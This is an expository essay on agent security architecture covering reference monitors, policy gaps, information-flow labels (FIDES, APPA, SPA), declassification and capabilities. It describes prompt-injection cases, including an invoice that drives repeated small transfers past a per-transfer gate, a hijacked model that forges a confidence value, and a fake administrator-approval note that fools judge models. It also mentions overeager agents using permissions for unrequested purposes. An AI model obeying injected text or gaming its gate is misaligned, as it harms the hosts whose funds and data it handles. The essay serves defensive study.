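# Architectural conformance versus actual safety in agent security patterns

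## What a security pattern fixes and what it leaves to the policy

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as file access, web requests, email or payments. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, finds tool requests in that text, runs the tools, returns the results to the model, keeps the session state and applies any controls. The host is the application or organisation that runs the agent and supplies its settings.

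A security pattern is a reusable arrangement of components that fixes which part of an agent system must check an action, and when. A typical pattern puts a gate in front of every tool call. A running system conforms to the pattern if it has the required components and they make the checks where the pattern says they should. The policy determines what the gate lets through. It consists of the rules, labels and lists that decide which actions and data flows a check permits, and it comes from the host. A system can therefore follow its pattern exactly and still carry out a harmful action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, found that every enforcement mechanism it covered assumes an honest policy author, and that none of the work examines what happens when the policy is wrong or too permissive.

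### Prompt injection and the untrusted model

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material containing text that its model treats as an instruction. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary back. The document contains a sentence telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and send internal data to a stranger's address. The user's request and the vendor's text reach the model as one stream of tokens, and the model may obey either. The host can add a warning to the prompt, but this does not guarantee that the model will comply.

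*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past model-based defences that try to separate instructions from data. It proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats a program, which can run without being trusted because it must request access to files and the network. The system can then refuse a request from the model without determining whether it resulted from an injected instruction, an honest mistake or a misaligned objective.

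### The reference monitor

The gate is an old idea. In 1972, a panel advising the US Air Force was worried that people with legitimate accounts on a shared computer might write programs to get at data above their clearance. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), set out a mechanism called a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised references. The monitor has to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. One commercial operating system of the day, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too big to meet the last requirement.

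Agent designers have adopted this picture almost unchanged, with the model replacing the malicious user. The trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the operating system, the isolation around the agent, the monitor and the policy in this base. Anderson's three requirements apply to the monitor but not to the contents of the list, which an external authority supplies in Anderson's account.

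*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness of this kind. The model proposes a call, and the harness turns it into a tool name and arguments. A decision function takes these, together with the session state and the policy, and returns one of three results: allow, ask a person, or deny. The tool runs only after this decision. For each call that ran, the log should show a permission decision before the start and a start before the end. An inspector could confirm all of this from the log without reading the policy's rules.

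Two principles from 1975 recur throughout the agent literature. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave both their standard form:

- Complete mediation: every protected action passes through the enforcement point.
- Least privilege: every program and every user works with the smallest set of permissions that the job needs.

Complete mediation requires every action to pass through a gate, so an engineer can check for it by looking for a path around the gate, without knowing anything about the host's business. It can still be hard to achieve. A gate on tool calls may check the command to run a script but not what the script then does, which is why *ActPlane* (2026) moves enforcement down to the operating system, where processes started by other processes are also visible. Least privilege, by contrast, is defined by what the job requires. A phone app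 does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its required permissions once. An agent gets a new job with every request, so somebody or something has to decide each time what that job requires.

### Conformance and safety in symbols

Let P be the set of actions the policy allows, I the set the host intends to allow, and E the set the agent executes. If the gate mediates every action and applies the policy correctly, the agent executes only actions the policy allows, so E ⊆ P. Conformance shows only this. Safety, in the sense that matters to the host, means that the agent executes only actions the host intends to allow, or E ⊆ I.

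Conformance (E ⊆ P) guarantees safety (E ⊆ I) only if P ⊆ I. When that holds, the host is safe whatever the agent tries. When it fails, some action is in P but outside I. An attacker who controls the agent can request that action, and a gate that works perfectly will run it. A well-behaved agent might never request it, but then the harm is avoided because of the model's behavior rather than the gate.

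A policy can err by allowing unwanted actions or by blocking wanted ones. If P is the set of actions the policy allows and I is the set of wanted actions, the policy is over-permissive when P minus I contains any actions. The actions in I minus P are wanted but blocked, which reduces the host's utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the controls in place.

A blocked invoice draws a complaint the same afternoon, but an unwanted permission draws none until somebody uses it. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that, in access controls generally, a mistake that refuses access shows up quickly while one that grants it may go unnoticed in normal use, and they concluded that access should be denied unless a rule allows it. A host that adjusts its policy in response to user complaints will tend to fix I minus P, usually by widening P.

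### An invented example: the payment gate

In a hypothetical case, a company lets an agent pay its invoices, and a gate in front of the payment tool allows any transfer under 500. An attacker sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to make ten transfers of 490 to the attacker's account. The agent complies. The gate checks each transfer and allows it, and the company loses 4,900.

This system would pass a conformance audit because no component failed. The gate ran every time, nobody tampered with it, and the log contains ten correct decisions.

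Now suppose the company adds a cumulative limit of 500 to the same gate. The first transfer brings the running total to 490 and passes. The second would bring it to 980, so the gate stops it, and the loss is 490. Adding this one rule reduces the loss by nine tenths without changing the architecture.

The new limit did not stop the first fraudulent transfer, which was still in P and outside I. A list of approved payees would stop it, provided the attacker's account is not on the list. The new limit also prevents a company with two genuine invoices of 300 from paying both, so I minus P has grown.

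The example also shows that P cannot always be a plain list of actions. Whether the second transfer is acceptable depends on the first, so P and I have to cover actions together with what came before them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that a gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a "safety property" and the gate can compute, from what it can observe, whether the sequence so far has broken the rule. A safety property is a rule where every violation happens at a definite step that nothing later can undo. A cumulative limit qualifies, since the gate only has to store the running total.

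Money is the easy case because a gate can add up the amounts. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder one. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent works the figures into a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary office work, but together they move salary information out of the company. To catch this, a gate needs a record of where the report's contents came from. Information-flow control provides one by labelling data with its source and permitted readers, then checking the labels before anyone uses or sends the data.

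### How P and I come apart

Some of the gap comes from simple mistakes in writing rules, as with the transfer limit. Other parts are harder to see, and the published designs contain good examples.

One thing left to the policy is the default for calls that no rule mentions, which the agent will propose sooner or later. In the system built by Palumbo and colleagues, the gate applies whatever default the deployment has chosen. In the decision procedure printed by Jin and colleagues, a call to a recognised tool that matches no rule goes through unless the tool's description requires confirmation. Both gates are in the right place, but how much they let through depends on a one-word setting.

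A security pattern also leaves open where the policy gets its facts. Jin and colleagues illustrate host-defined policy with a customer-support agent that may send a reply on its own if a confidence value is at least 0.9. The rule is architecturally sound, since the model proposes an action and the runtime decides whether to allow it. But the runtime relies on a confidence value that the untrusted model supplies as an argument in its request, so a hijacked model can get a message sent by writing 0.95.

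Some intentions are also hard to write as formal rules. No formal policy language has a predicate for "sensitive" that fits every context, so it cannot fully express an instruction like "Do not share sensitive data". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem. In practice, policy authors substitute something checkable, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) does so openly. It requires an agent to attach a machine-checkable proof to each tool call, showing that the call keeps the terms of a contract. One example contract covers a family's trip with a total budget of 2,000 euros. The agent can split the money as it likes if it proves each time that the total, including fees, stays within the limit, so the policy author doesn't have to foresee every combination of payments that could exceed the budget. The family also wants a suitable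 hotel, which no formula can define. The contract instead requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from a model and prompt that both parties fix in advance, and it treats that rating as true. If the model overrates a bad hotel, the proof still succeeds. The paper acknowledges that enforcement cannot repair an agreement that has the wrong content.

The person who knows I is often not the person who writes P. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared who writes agent policies with how reliably systems enforce them. Ordinary users mostly write instructions in plain language, which work only as far as the model follows them. Operating systems and deterministic engines enforce rules that the most privileged staff write in specialised notations. So the most reliably enforced policies tend to be one person's translation of what someone else wants. Saltzer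 and Schroeder had already warned that a user who must translate protection needs into a very different specification language will make errors.

Writing I as a set makes the logic clear, but it is an idealisation, because nobody can list its members and compare them with P. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) points out that whether a call went over budget has a definite answer once the call is over, but whether it did what the user wanted has no ground truth. There are only signals such as complaints and corrections, which depend heavily on how things turned out. The same difficulty applies to actions that nobody asked for. The review of coding-agent research cited above notes that an overeager agent may use a permission it legitimately holds for a purpose its user never requested, and a fixed grant of permission does not forbid that.

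### Structural integrity and semantic safety

Designers of these systems mostly acknowledge this limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures the constraints its writers intended. Palumbo and colleagues assume in their threat model that the policy faithfully represents what the user intends, and their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a gate that runs on logical rules, notes that a deterministic decision can still be incorrect. A wrong rule or a missing exception gives the same wrong result every time.

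*Kairos* (2026) is the clearest example of this division. It isolates an agent so that every effect on the outside world passes through a monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside observes an effect the monitor refused. These guarantees are strong, but they hold whatever the monitor decides, even if it approves everything.

ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, distinguishes structural integrity from semantic safety. Structural integrity covers what a deterministic program can verify, namely that the right contract governs an operation, that data has the required form, and that each step left its record. Semantic safety concerns meaning and consequences, such as whether content is harmful or appropriate in its context. In ElBendary's example of a system that screens job applications, a deterministic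 verifier can check that the scoring step did not use a protected attribute such as an applicant's sex, but it cannot detect whether a permitted feature is acting as a proxy for that attribute. The architecture hands such questions to a separate layer of classifiers and models, and ElBendary's seventh proposition is that the architecture does not guarantee how well that layer works. If the remaining semantic risk is above what the host can accept, adding structural controls will not reduce it.

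This split is close to the one between P and I, but not identical. A policy can fail over semantic questions, but it can also be wrong about structural matters, as the payment gate's policy was. A running total is easy to check, but the company had not asked for one. ElBendary also allows for this kind of failure, since the correctness of the whole system depends on complete and accurate contracts. The propositions are reasoned arguments under stated assumptions, not formal proofs, and ElBendary has not yet tested the architecture on a working prototype.

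### The case for patterns

The pattern is still useful. Without complete mediation, P hardly matters, because the agent can act without going through the gate. Without any gate, there is no manageable way to determine what the agent could do, because that depends on the model, the prompt, and every document the agent might read. With a gate, P defines what the agent can do, and P is one explicit object that a person can read and a program can test. In the payment example, the fault is in a single rule, and a reviewer who asked what would happen with ten payments would have found it before the attacker did.

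*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* claims three advantages for explicit policies. First, people can explain a decision by pointing to a rule. Second, analysts can check the rules against a specification as well as test them against known attacks. Third, tightening is monotonic, meaning that if a host replaces P with a subset of P, and the gate and the meaning of the rules stay the same, everything the old policy excluded remains excluded. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, since a change that fixes one bad behaviour may bring back another. The gate can also stay in place when the model behind it is replaced. Chen and colleagues report that new rules in their system take effect without any change to the agents, prompts or models, though their guarantee covers only actions that pass through the gate.

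Taken to its limit, monotonic tightening leaves P empty. An empty P is a subset of every I, so an agent that runs under it is perfectly safe but does nothing. A useful policy stays within I while blocking as few wanted actions as possible, and how close it comes to that depends on how well its author knows the host's business. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a narrow concentration on protection mechanisms, "especially those logically impossible to defeat", may produce false confidence in the whole system.

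## What proofs about information flow guarantee, given a policy

Several research groups have proved theorems about agents that use information-flow control, the labelling method that can catch a leak like the one in the payroll example. The theorems cover every run of the agent, including those in which an attacker controls what the model does. They hold for whatever labels and rules the host supplies, even if the labels are wrong.

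### Labels and how they combine

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether an untrusted party could have written it. The simplest scheme has two confidentiality labels, public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high), and two integrity labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U).

Labels have an order, written ⊑, that shows which way data may flow. Public data may go into a secret file, so L ⊑ H, and trusted text may go into an untrusted document, so T ⊑ U. When a system combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A summary of a secret memo and a public one is therefore secret, and a reply that draws on a trusted request and an untrusted web page is untrusted. A lattice is an ordered set of labels in which every pair has a join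 and a meet, the opposite of a join.

A more useful confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. A label with fewer readers is more restrictive. The join of two labels is the intersection of their sets, since only someone allowed to read both sources may read a mixture of them. Integrity labels can similarly be sets of possible writers. Their join is the union, because anyone who could write to either source could have influenced the mixture.

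### How FIDES applies labels to an agent

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that runs an agent under these rules. Labels enter with tool results. A wrapper around the email tool, for example, can label each message with its sender and recipients as the permitted readers and mark the body as untrusted. The user's request and the system prompt normally start out trusted and public. The harness then repeats four steps:

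1. It adds the newest message to the conversation and raises the conversation's label to the join of the old label and the message's label.
2. It sends the conversation to the model. It does not try to work out which parts influenced the answer, so the answer gets the join of the labels of everything the model saw.
3. If the answer is a tool call, the harness checks the labels on the call and its arguments against the policy. The tool runs only if the check succeeds.
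4. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on any stored data the tool read. The result becomes the newest message, and the loop starts again.

An agent run this way soon becomes useless, because one untrusted email in the conversation makes every later tool call untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding data that would raise the conversation's label. It stores the email body in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the task requires reading the text, a second model with no tools can read it, and its answer goes into another variable.

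Costa and colleagues give two example policies for the check in step 3:

- **Consequential actions.** A call with real consequences may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The call itself is trusted only if the model proposed it in a conversation free of untrusted data.
- **Confidentiality.** A call may send data through a channel only if every reader of the channel may read the data. If S is the set of permitted readers and R is the set of people on the channel, the condition is R ⊆ S.

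The confidentiality rule alone does not stop prompt injection. A hijacked agent could still send a foolish email, but only to people allowed to read its contents.

### The same check with right and wrong labels

Suppose an agent summarises two documents. A, B and C may read the first one, and B, C and D may read the second. The summary gets the label

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

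If the agent tries to email the summary to D, the channel's readers are {D}. D is not in {B, C}, so the gate blocks the email. It does so even if the summary uses only the second document, which D is allowed to read, because the label depends on everything in the model's context, whether or not the summary uses it.

Now suppose the host has labelled both documents as readable by everyone. The intersection is again everyone, which includes D, so the email goes out. Every component has worked correctly. The harness computed the join, the gate ran before the call, and the condition R ⊆ S was true for the assigned labels.

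A single wrong label is enough to leak a document. If the host mislabels the first document but labels the second correctly, the join is {B, C, D}, and D receives the contents of a document meant for A, B and C.

### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

The property that Costa and colleagues prove is called explicit secrecy. Take one run of the agent and write down the sequence of tool calls it made, as a function g that turns the stored data at the start into the stored data at the end. Then change the secret parts of the starting data and apply the same g again. If the public parts come out the same whatever secrets went in, the run satisfies explicit secrecy. In symbols, where d₁ and d₂ are two starting states and =_L means "equal in their public parts":

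d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

The host's labels decide which parts count as public, so a mislabelled secret is outside the theorem's protection.

Because g stays fixed, explicit secrecy does not cover what an observer could learn from *which* calls the agent made. For example, an agent might read a confidential file about a merger, then refresh the company's public press page if the deal is going ahead and its public jobs page if not. Neither call includes any text from the file, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy, but anyone who can see which page changed learns whether the merger is going ahead. The model also excludes timing and the size of network packets.

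Noninterference closes the gap left by g. It requires the agent's public results to be the same for every set of secrets, even if the agent would choose different calls for each. This would severely limit an agent. Once a tool had read anything secret, the agent could no longer call any tool with publicly visible effects, since the decision to call it might depend on the secret. An assistant that had opened one confidential email could not then post a public notice, even one the user had dictated word for word. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property for this reason, and point out that web browsers and the phone-monitoring system TaintDroid also use it.

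### The benchmark results and the policies behind them

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model and no policy checks, a basic agent fell for 152 injections. FIDES with its checks switched off fell for 21. With checks on, every design they tested fell for none, including the basic agent. The hiding of data in variables mattered mainly for utility, as the share of tasks completed without an attack shows:

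| Design (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES with checks completed between 54.3% and 68.0% of tasks, depending on the setting. Some of the remaining failures are correct behavior under the policy. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what a prompt injection tries to make an agent do.

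The result of zero successful attacks depends on a policy that the researchers wrote. AgentDojo comes without labels, so they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a clean way to test the mechanism, but in a real deployment nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will use.

The rules in the test were also looser than the two examples above. Of the 27 tools in the policy, 21, including the one for sending money, had a rule that checks whether the call is trusted and ignores the labels on its arguments. An agent could therefore take an account number from an untrusted invoice and pay it, provided the model passed the number along in a variable without reading it. FIDES can express a tighter rule, such as one that requires a message's recipient, but not its text, to be trusted. The tested policy had no such rule for payments.

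The results also depend on what counted as an attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded some successful attacks with the checks on, three of them against FIDES. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and removed them from the count. In some, the scorer had counted a call that the gate blocked. In others, the attacker got what the injected text asked for because the policy allowed it, as when an injection put an event with no other participants into the user's calendar. Costa and colleagues add that a host could easily change the policy to block such cases. In the notation of the previous section, the test shows that E stayed inside P. An unwanted calendar entry is in P, but a host that minds such entries would say it is outside I.

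CaMeL, a design that keeps the planning model away from untrusted text, attaches a separate policy to each tool. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, say these policies can express conditions that labels alone cannot, but that the guarantees then depend on every policy being correct and complete. They prefer a uniform flow rule for the whole system. Their agent writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker tracks both the data each step uses and the data that decides each branch. This covers leaks through the choice of tool calls, which explicit secrecy leaves out.

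On AgentDojo, the uniform rule reduced successful attacks to zero, but it also cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because so many legitimate tasks need to act on outside data. Girrens and Wang's threat model treats the label orderings, the policy for each tool and the link between tool names and real tools as trusted settings, so whoever deploys the agent must get them right.

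### Deliberate exceptions

Most useful systems leak some information on purpose. For example, a password prompt reveals when a guess is wrong. This is called declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* sorts the published approaches by what information is released, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

A rule about *what* may go out has a neat mathematical form. It sorts the possible secrets into classes and requires the public output to be the same for all secrets in a class. Suppose a system s may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even. Then

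m mod 2 = n mod 2 implies s(m) = s(n),

so replacing 4 with 10 must change nothing that an outsider can see. Noninterference is the special case with a single class containing every secret.

A proof can establish that a program respects its security classes, but somebody has to choose those classes, and mistakes in the choice can be hard to spot. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a rule that allows a shop to log four digits of a card number at each purchase. The rule does not restrict who picks the digits, so an attacker who can request different digits at different purchases can obtain the whole number. They also examine a definition under which a programmer lists the expressions that may be released. If the list contains a reversibly encrypted form of a secret, a program that prints the secret itself satisfies the definition, because the encrypted form mathematically contains all the same information,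 even if nobody could decrypt it in practice.

Robust declassification addresses the "who" question by requiring that an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches. FIDES's tested rule for sending email is a version of this. It allows an email if the recipients are entitled to the contents or if the call came from a trusted conversation. The second condition assumes that a release is intentional if nobody untrusted could have influenced it. But if an employee asks the agent to send the client list to a private address, no untrusted text is involved, so the rule allows a release that the user intended but the host very likely did not.

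Other designs restrict where and when data can be released. The runtime in *Agent libOS* (2026) allows each release only once, for one exact payload, sender and destination, and ties it to the current versions of the source data and the policy. A registry owned by the host determines which recipients are trusted. The paper does not claim noninterference or any control over what a recipient does afterwards.

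In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) include the exception in their theorem. Their system, FlowSeal, guards the private records that a personal assistant can read. They prove that no run can write content derived from a protected record to an outside destination unless a function called "declassify" wrongly returns SAFE. That function is a separate language model that compares the protected records with the outgoing text. The theorem is useful because it narrows a question about the whole agent to a question about one classifier, which a host can test separately. It does not make classification easier, and it applies only to records registered as sensitive. FlowSeal also always permits writes to people on the owner's trusted list.

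Endorsement, the counterpart for integrity, is a decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for some purpose. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, only endorsement relaxes noninterference for integrity. FIDES offers a limited form based on how much information an answer can carry. Suppose a user asks the agent to check the latest emails for a meeting request and create the event if there is one. The model cannot read the emails without becoming untrusted, so it sends a yes-or-no question to the second, tool-less model. Constrained decoding, which limits the tokens a model can produce, restricts the reply to a single bit. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection, so a policy may accept it in a consequential action.

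That is a reasonable judgment about injected instructions, which take more than one bit to express. But whether one bit is harmless depends on what the system uses it for. In the meeting example, an attacker who can email the user controls the bit, and so controls whether the event gets created. The second model also takes the date and participants from the same email. This may be fine for a calendar. If the question were "does this message confirm that the supplier has new bank details?", the same bit could be very useful to the attacker. Bits also add up over repeated questions, as the card digits do over repeated purchases.

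One principle that Sabelfeld and Sands propose for this field is that adding a declassification to a secure program should never make it count as insecure. This makes sense, since permitting more cannot turn a permitted program into a forbidden one. But it also means that a host can keep adding exceptions, and the program will still count as secure even as the guarantee weakens. An auditor therefore has to read the list of exceptions to know what "secure" guarantees.

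### What a monitor can enforce at all

Some limits apply to every gate, whatever its policy. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a mechanism can use only the current run, up to the present moment. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations happen at a definite step. For example, it can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who stops has taken no forbidden step.

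Information flow fails this test because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor can't observe those other runs. Schneider concluded that a monitor said to prevent information flow actually enforces a stricter rule that implies there is no such flow. His example forbids sending any message after reading any file, which prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless messages. Refusing to send D a summary that uses only the document D may read is the same kind of error, and FIDES and SPA lose part of their utility because they base decisions on a single run.

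In Schneider's example, the policy author must also make sure that "send" covers every way of sending, or the rule won't work. Schneider warned that some of these ways may be buried deep in the system. Costa and colleagues had to deal with one of them. A message that contains a link can carry data out over the web, so they added a condition that blocks outgoing messages with untrusted links. Without that condition, the proof and the gate would have been unchanged, but the link would have gone through.

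*What Can Be Enforced?* extends this theory to agents. Its running example is an assistant that must not email personal data to anyone off an approved list, transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in a day, or send anything after the user revokes access. A gate can enforce the last two rules using its own records and a trustworthy clock. Enforcing the first requires determining whether an email contains personal data, which can't be done with counters. The theorem treats the answer as a bit supplied from outside, so what a gate can enforce always depends on the bits it receives.

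In practice the bit often comes from a model acting as judge. The paper tested 23 such judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo. When calibrated to miss at most 5% of violations, every judge blocked everything. In a further test of 11 judges, adding a 16-token note about an administrator's prior approval to the judge's input raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of them. These results show how much a gate with a sound proof can depend on a judge that has no proof, but the test items were short instructions without the context of a real tool call, so the figures are only a rough guide to how a deployed judge would perform.

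The same paper proves that if a policy language allows two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can decide in general whether a given set of rules will ever block anything. A program can always decide this for a more restricted language, which still covers spending caps, quotas and revocation. A host that wants to analyse its policy later therefore has a reason to choose a restricted language at the start.

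### Recovering from a failed check

A join never makes a label less restricted, so an agent that has read a suspicious web page stays untrusted for the rest of the conversation. FIDES as tested does tell the model that a call was blocked, so the model can try something else, but any call that needs a trusted conversation stays blocked. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that once a call fails because the data is too untrusted or too confidential, no sequence of further reads will clear it. Something outside the ordinary flow has to change, and the paper's system gives the agent a list of approved ways to change it.

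- A *ruling* is permission for one exact call, from a person, a fixed rule or another model. It leaves the labels as they were, so the next call needs its own permission.
- A *sanitizer* produces a cleaned copy of the data, for instance with personal details removed, and the copy gets a less restrictive label.
- A *cast* assigns a label to data from a tool that nobody has labelled yet, up to a limit set in advance.
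- A *child branch* is a temporary copy of the conversation that reads the risky material in place of the main one. It can return a few values in a fixed form, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and the harness then discards it.

APPA also checks a call against the label the call would produce. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it out in a single step. Checking only the conversation's label before the call would miss this, because the agent has not read the ledger yet. APPA blocks the call before it runs because the tool's contract declares that it reads the ledger. If the contract omitted the ledger, APPA would let the tool send the email.

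Kravchenko and colleagues prove that even a model fully controlled by an attacker cannot get a blocked release through unless an approver's mandate covers it. The mandates, contracts, sanitizers and casts belong to the trusted computing base, and they warn that misconfigured ones "can create false assurance". The fixed form of a child branch's answer has the same limit as FIDES's single bit. It guarantees that the severity is one of the allowed levels, but a hijacked branch can still pick the wrong one.

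The tests compared APPA with two setups built from the FIDES mechanisms in Microsoft's agent framework. They left out AgentDojo because current frontier models already resist its attacks without any defence. For the same reason, FIDES's 2025 result of zero successful attacks is limited evidence about newer attacks. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios, APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks and no attack succeeded. The FIDES setups completed 36% to 46% of tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. Much of APPA's utility comes from recovery. Without the list of remedies, one model's completion rate fell to 35.0%, though still no attack succeeded.

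The attack figures are weaker evidence about architecture. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the policies they gave the FIDES setups did not encode several constraints that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and approval by an outside authority. On a second benchmark, one FIDES setup had no check on the path from the agent's memory to the user. Under ordinary prompts, that setup completed all 150 runs of the memory tasks, while APPA completed 71. When the prompts encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in the data, 103 of 150 attacks through that path succeeded.

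## What capability systems guarantee and what they leave to people

Capabilities control which resources a piece of code can act on, while information-flow labels control where data may go. Capabilities remove one common cause of misused authority, but somebody still has to decide who gets which capability.

### Access lists and the confused deputy

An access list belongs to a resource, such as a file, and records who may use it. When a program asks for the file by name, the operating system checks whether that program is on the list. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names the resource and gives the right to use it, so a program without one can't use the file even if it knows the file's name.

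The difference matters when a program works on someone else's behalf. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a company that sold time on its computers and offered its customers a compiler. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write to the system directory that held the statistics file. That directory also held the billing file. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

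The operating system had checked the access and applied its rule correctly. The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and nothing in its request showed whose permission it was using. Authority that applies to whatever a program does, no matter who asked for it, is called ambient authority. A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority to carry out another's wishes.

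With capabilities, the customer would have to pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one. The compiler would hold a separate capability for the statistics file and use it only for statistics.

An agent that obeys an injected invoice is the same kind of deputy, because its access to the bank account comes from the company and the payee comes from the attacker. Capabilities can separate the company's authority from the attacker's input, but they can't correct a bad decision about which capabilities to grant. If the company gives the compiler one capability for the whole system directory, and the compiler uses it to open any file name a customer types, the billing file is exposed again. In the earlier notation, the agent's capabilities determine P, and whoever grants them must ensure that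 P ⊆ I.

### Isolated compartments with badly checked interfaces

Older evidence shows how often deputies get confused when the isolation around them works. Engineers sometimes split a program into compartments so that a break-in to one part cannot spread. A sandbox confines a risky component, such as an image library, and a safebox protects a sensitive one, such as the code that holds encryption keys. Compartments cannot read each other's memory, but they still have to call each other.

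Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, studied calls between compartments. They assumed that the isolation held and that an attacker fully controlled one compartment. Their tool, ConfFuzz, ran undivided programs and altered the data crossing a boundary where engineers might divide them. It counted a bug when the other side, the victim, crashed. Across 25 applications and 39 scenarios it found 629 distinct bugs, and only three scenarios had none. More than 75% of the scenarios had at least one bug that made the victim write to memory it should not have touched. In every safebox scenario, where a trusted component is isolated from the rest of the program, the attacker could make the victim read from an address of the attacker's choice.

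One of the attacks closely resembles Hardy's story. A safebox holds the keys for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the rest of the program calls an encryption function inside the safebox. The caller supplies the memory addresses of the text to encrypt, the place for the result, and the key. An attacker can give the address of the secret key as the text to encrypt, and the address of a key they already know as the encryption key. The function then reads the secret key, encrypts it with the known key, and returns the result, which the attacker can decrypt without ever having read the safebox's memory. To prevent this, engineers have to redesign the function to keep its own record of valid keys and refuse input that overlaps them.

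The size of an interface did not predict the number of bugs (correlation below 0.1). The Apache web server's module interface has a single function but 71 bugs, because each call passes a structure with more than 75 fields. A library interface for writing XML had no bugs, even though the tests covered all 47 of its functions. Data flows through it in only one direction, so the library cannot send anything harmful back.

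Unforgeable references solve part of this problem. CHERI, a processor design that makes memory pointers into capabilities, stops an attacker from inventing an address. But an object's validity also depends on what the interface means by it, which a processor can't determine. Another system, RLBox, forces programmers to write a check before they use data from a sandbox, but it doesn't guarantee that the check is correct.

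Lefeuvre and colleagues tested programs whose developers never expected one part to attack another, so their results apply to isolation added afterwards and less to compartments designed from scratch. A company is in much the same position as those developers when it takes an internal function written for its own trusted programs and offers it to an agent as a tool.

### Tracking capabilities in Scala

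A programming language can also provide capabilities. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines such a capability as an ordinary program value, such as a file handle, that authorises a specific effect. Code can perform the effect only while it holds the value.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a harness called TACIT. The agent writes short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools one at a time, and the compiler checks each program before it runs. A function's type records which capabilities it can reach. A function that turns text into text and also writes to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} String`. A pure function from text to text, which reaches no capabilities, has the type `String -> String`.

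When the agent reads a file from a classified directory, it gets the contents in a wrapper called `Classified`. The wrapper's `map` method accepts only pure functions, applies them to the contents, and wraps the result. The agent can therefore count the words in a secret contract, but if it tries to write the contract to an ordinary file or send it over the network, the function's type includes a capability, so the compiler rejects the program. To get a summary, the agent can pass the wrapped text to a second, trusted model, whose answer also comes back wrapped. If the agent prints the answer, the user sees the text and the agent sees only `Classified(****)`.

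Checking a whole program before it runs also avoids half-finished actions. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns a value of the wrong type. The compiler rejects the whole program, so the balance is still 100.

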